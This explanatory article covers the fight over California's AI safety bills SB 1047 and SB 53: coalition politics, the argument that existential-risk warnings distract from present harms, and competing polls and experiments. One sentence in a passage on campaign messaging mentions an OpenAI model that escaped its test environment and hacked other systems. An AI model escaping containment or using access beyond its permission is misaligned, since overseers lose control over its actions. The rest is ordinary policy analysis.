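Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that Wiener had already watered the bill down and industry had ignored the concessions. He thought Ball had to show that some hidden group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker version. He compared the "unholy alliance" to the Western Allies' wartime partnership with "some unsavory socialists", during which the Allies remained committed to capitalism and democracy. He concluded that safety advocates should see what each side offered and take the better deal.

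SB 53 consists largely of transparency rules and whistleblower protection, two of Ball's three suggestions. More than half of SB 1047's registered opponents did not register against it, so a weaker bill did quiet some opponents, although it had to be much weaker. The sponsors kept their partners, brought in more children's, privacy and tech-accountability groups than before, and still campaigned for a narrow bill, a combination that Ball and Alexander had not discussed. No legislator appears to have introduced the omnibus bill Wiblin described.

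Commentators have continued to disagree about whether AI safety needs a broad movement. Waging Nonviolence (2025) called for one that would connect the Hollywood writers' strike, walkouts by tech workers, wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms, and insiders' warnings of existential risk. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht warned that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes the opposite view, citing a violent attack by someone afraid of AI. It suggests that such violence was foreseeable because safety advocates had raised the alarm before building a coalition that could channel people's anger into politics.

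### Three kinds of alliance

People who favor a broad alliance often mean different things by it. Partners may share beliefs, share an opponent, or trade support, and each kind of alliance breaks down for different reasons.

The political scientist Paul Sabatier used the term "advocacy coalition" for people in different organizations who share basic beliefs about a policy and coordinate their work over years. Nathan Robinson, editor of the socialist magazine *Current Affairs*, moved toward that kind of alliance when he changed his mind about AI. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says he used to dismiss most claims about AI as hype, partly because they came from people who had oversold cryptocurrency. Using the tools convinced him they were powerful, and he now worries about engineered pandemics and cyberattacks as well as deepfake pornography. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral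 Codex Ten, thinks safety advocates have broadened their concerns too. He writes that around 2010 they could foresee only runaway superintelligence, but now they also worry about bioterrorism, war between great powers and inequality caused by AI.

An alliance of this kind can survive a lost campaign, but it can't survive if its members stop believing in the danger. If years passed without anything resembling a catastrophe, partners who had relied on expert warnings might reasonably drop out. Groups that agree about a danger may also disagree about the remedy. For example, two groups can both fear AI-assisted bioweapons but disagree about whether companies should publish their models' weights.

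Scholars of revolutions call a group united mainly by what it opposes a "negative coalition". Garrison Lovely made the case for one in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, again in a passage Alexander quotes. He acknowledged trade-offs between immediate harms and existential risks, but saw trillion-dollar companies on one side and civil society groups on the other: "In short, it's capitalism versus humanity." His *Jacobin* article on the veto, *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), says the AI industry especially wants to avoid liability. People worried about either kind of harm share an interest in liability, since a company that resists paying for a cyberattack will probably also resist paying for a biased hiring tool. *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously*, an essay for left-wing organizers, goes further, saying the argument works with "anti-corporate priors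 alone", so readers need not accept that AI could cause extinction.

Alexander warned against making too much of the *Jacobin* article, because Lovely is an effective altruist. He put more weight on the magazine's willingness to publish it.

An alliance against a common opponent is at risk when the opponent splits or makes one of the partners an offer. Anthropic's support for SB 53 was a mild example of this problem. A safety group could welcome the company as an ally while a union still saw it as a seller of software that replaces workers. The 2026 federal draft strained the alliance more by offering audits in return for preemption.

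Groups can trade support without sharing beliefs or a common enemy. Political scientists call this logrolling when legislators do it with votes. Alexander's advice to compare deals and Wiblin's omnibus bill both involve this kind of trade. It requires trust, because one partner usually gets its law first and can then stop helping the other. A single bill avoids that problem by passing everything in one vote, but it gives employers, hospitals and AI developers a reason to fight the same bill. Separate bills divide the opposition, but the partner whose bill comes later has no guarantee of support. In California, the safety groups never registered support for the contested labor and civil-rights bills, so if there was a trade, the public record shows only one side of it.

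### Why a present-harm advocate might refuse

Advocates focused on AI's present harms can have good reason to stay out of an alliance even if the catastrophic risks are real. Because unions and women's groups are known for representing people with ordinary problems, their support gives a frontier AI bill a legitimacy that AI researchers and their funders can't supply. If legislators pass that bill and feel they have dealt with AI, a partner group's own bill has to wait, and the group has already given the safety groups the support they wanted from it.

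Nobody seems to have published that whole argument about SB 1047 or SB 53, but several writers have made parts of it. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in 2023 that talk of existential risk diverts attention from demonstrated harms and serves technology companies' interests, according to *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). An article in Flux argues that companies warn about a hypothetical threat because doing so takes far less sacrifice than fixing what their products do now. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A *Nature* editorial called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it.

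The companies' behavior in 2024 is the best answer to the charge about their interests. If catastrophic risk were an easy distraction, Google, Meta and OpenAI should have welcomed a law about it, but all three opposed SB 1047. Alexander suspected that the left's belief in such a ploy had been the "real barrier" to working together, and hoped the fight over the bill had removed it. The answer is weaker for SB 53, which became law with Anthropic's support and required little new work from the company. The point in Flux about sacrifice is therefore a stronger objection to SB 53 than to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

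*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the distraction argument premise by premise. The argument depends on talk of existential risk having certain effects, such as more hype and investment or more prominence for technology executives, and on those effects drawing effort away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT made people excited about generative AI and worry about existential risk followed. It concedes that talk of catastrophe could distract to some extent if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that do not exist and explicitly plays down current harms. Most of SB 1047's partners did not write this way in their letters, which often mentioned deepfakes, social media or corporate power.

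Neither answer resolves the worry about legitimacy, because a sincere ally can still fail to return a favor. A union can protect itself by asking for something first, such as a safety group's signature on the coalition letter for the union's own bill.

### What the SB 1047 polls asked

Both sides in the SB 1047 fight claimed public support, and support for the bill in their polls ranged from 28 to 78 percent. The sponsors' figure of 77 percent comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Respondents heard that companies developing the "next generation of most powerful AI systems" would have to "test for safety risks before releasing them". If a test showed that a system could cause "catastrophic harm to society", such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or could face action by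 the Attorney General. This short description of the bill is fair, but it omits opposing arguments and any mention of cost.

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll with the opposite result, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), conducted for the firm Bold Decision. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new agency and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that, according to some people, such rules could drive companies, investment and jobs out of the state. The question did not mention safety tests, weapons or cyberattacks.

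The Chamber told The American Prospect that the poll question came directly from the bill's language, and pointed to the financial penalties. But the bill's cost threshold excluded nearly every small startup, and Brookings says opponents misrepresented which developers the bill covered. An unaffiliated Democratic strategist told the magazine it was surprising that such a question had produced "only" 46 percent opposition.

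The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants regulation to prevent AI catastrophes, had meanwhile run its own polls. In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), respondents read supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons and opponents' charge that those warnings were "fear mongering" and would lead to needless red tape. Critics distrusted AIPI's polling, so its director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Ball, who opposed the bill. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, respondents first read a summary of the bill's safety protocols, audits, new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. They then read that opponents feared "centralization of power within the AI industry", particularly through harm to open-source AI, along with supporters' arguments about cyberattacks and biological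 weapons.

Another poll, Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), measured opinion outside California and reused most of the Binder question. YouGov ran it for the group, which is the national counterpart of one of the bill's sponsors.

| Poll in 2024 | Sample | What respondents learned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | The bill's safety purpose | 77% | – |
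| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Arguments on both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Costs and bureaucracy | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | The bill's safety purpose | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments on both sides | 62% | 25% |

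The dash means that the published summary gives no figure for opposition. Question wording clearly accounts for most of the gaps between the polls, but it can't account for all of them, because the samples differ and Wiener amended the bill between May and September. The two polls that described only the bill's safety purpose came within a point of each other, although one covered California and the other the whole country. The jointly worded poll and the Chamber's poll covered the same kind of voter a month apart, but their results differ by 34 points.

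The 62-to-25 result is the most trustworthy because an opponent of the bill helped write the question. AIPI's July wording had produced nearly the same support, which suggests that poll was less slanted than critics thought. A clear majority of Californians probably favored SB 1047 after hearing a little from each side.

Later questions in the joint poll showed weaker support. When the opponents' case included the claim that laws should focus on current harms, 54 percent sided with supporters and 28 percent with opponents. This was the closest any of these polls came to testing the distraction argument on voters, but the question combined it with two other objections, about concentrated power and leaving long-term risks to the federal government. When respondents saw the names of prominent backers, including Hinton, Musk and SEIU California, alongside critics such as Pelosi and Breed, the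 split was 48 to 33 percent. The poll can't isolate the effect of the union's endorsement because the question listed it with the others.

The answer options also affected the results. In AIPI's July poll, 52 percent wanted Newsom to sign the bill, 14 percent wanted a veto and 34 percent were unsure. In the national poll, which did not offer "not sure" on that question, 80 percent said he should sign. The Guardian later cited the 80 percent as a figure for Americans in general, without mentioning that the question had no "not sure" option.

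These polls measured opinion more than commitment. In July, 47 percent of AIPI's respondents said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, which helps explain how Newsom could veto a popular bill. Although the sponsors already had majority support among voters, this result suggests they also needed partner organizations that a governor would hesitate to disappoint.

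### Opinion on SB 53 and the partisan risk

Nobody seems to have run similar competing polls on SB 53, but one independent survey asked about much of its content. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports answers that YouGov collected from 1,601 Californian adults between 27 June and 24 July 2025. Advisers from TechEquity and industry commented on the survey, but the Carnegie team decided on the questions. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that government should require companies to test their most advanced systems and give a detailed plan for preventing harm. Seventy-nine percent supported protecting technology whistleblowers who report illegal uses of AI, with almost equal support among Democrats and Republicans.

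CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, was the provision closest to the economic sponsor's own program, but it had less support than the safety provisions, at only 45 percent. Most Democrats favored it, while Republicans leaned against it, with 42 percent opposed. The safety provisions appealed more to Republican voters.

Ball fears that a broad alliance would make AI safety a left-wing cause. His own joint poll found that 53 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats favored SB 1047. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue. According to Attack of the Fanboy, the signatories of the 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration included the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress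 of Christian Leaders. Unions and safety groups have worked together for more than two years without driving conservatives away, though that could change if a party leader made AI a partisan issue.

The surveys also suggest how partners might campaign together. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence of messages worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with possible catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, but these support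 the idea that hearing about present harms can lead people to worry about future ones. The distraction argument concerns the reverse effect, in which attention to future harms reduces concern about present ones.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries

Hoes and Gilardi tested that effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks from AI, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated various harms. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterward.

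| Study in 2024 | Participants | Effect of existential-risk headlines on views of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1, February | 3,000 in the US | AI seemed more capable of causing them (+0.18 on a 5-point scale) |
| 2, May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Their impact seemed smaller (−0.42 on a 10-point scale); they seemed more likely (+0.36) |
| 3, June | 4,800 in the US | No clear effect on capability, likelihood or impact |

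The existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, both on a 5-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

The drop of 0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction argument. After correction for testing many hypotheses at once, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. The rise in perceived likelihood in the same study was much weaker after correction. The third study was larger and found a small, statistically insignificant rise of 0.11 instead of a drop, so the earlier drop was probably due to chance. But the third study was not an exact repeat, because its participants rated every statement, while those in the second study rated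 one per category.

The text of Hoes and Gilardi's paper, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction, is more careful than its title. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* is less careful than that text, citing the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of discussion of present ones.

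The experiments have other limits. The researchers recruited participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced them only for ideology and gender. Each participant saw a handful of headlines once, whereas the critics object to years of coverage. Participants rated harms on separate scales and could give every harm a high score, so the main results do not show which problem people would choose if they could fund only one.

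No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk on a book that Soares co-wrote. They found that many newcomers to the topic became more worried about extinction. The survey did not cover present harms, and people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual.

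### Why public concern does not settle the agenda

Worrying about bioweapons does not make people worry less about biased hiring software. But the distraction argument is mostly about committee hearings, lobbyists' hours and foundation grants, which are limited in a way that concern is not. A foundation could move its whole AI budget from discrimination to catastrophic risk without changing any voter's mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals, which leaves open how institutions set agendas, spend money and direct regulators' attention.

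California's AI legislation has followed public concern only loosely. In the Carnegie survey by Klaus and colleagues, 48 percent named bias or discrimination among their biggest worries about AI, and 38 percent named its use to help build or acquire chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Eighty-three percent wanted companies to tell people what personal information an automated system uses in important decisions about them. The legislature passed SB 53, which addresses the weapons risk, but let AB 1018, the bill on automated decisions, die. Projected costs and the long list of opponents explain the different outcomes better than public opinion does.

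Safety groups also had trouble turning opinion into law. AIPI's *Poll*, conducted on 4 and 5 August 2024, found that 56 percent of California voters wanted to keep SB 1047's Frontier Model Division and 69 percent wanted broad whistleblower protection that included contractors. Wiener removed the division within two weeks, and SB 53 left out contractors. Polls like these can show which demands are popular, but to find out whether one cause took resources from the other, researchers would need foundations' grant records, advocates' staff time and committee calendars from before and after catastrophic risk became a political issue.
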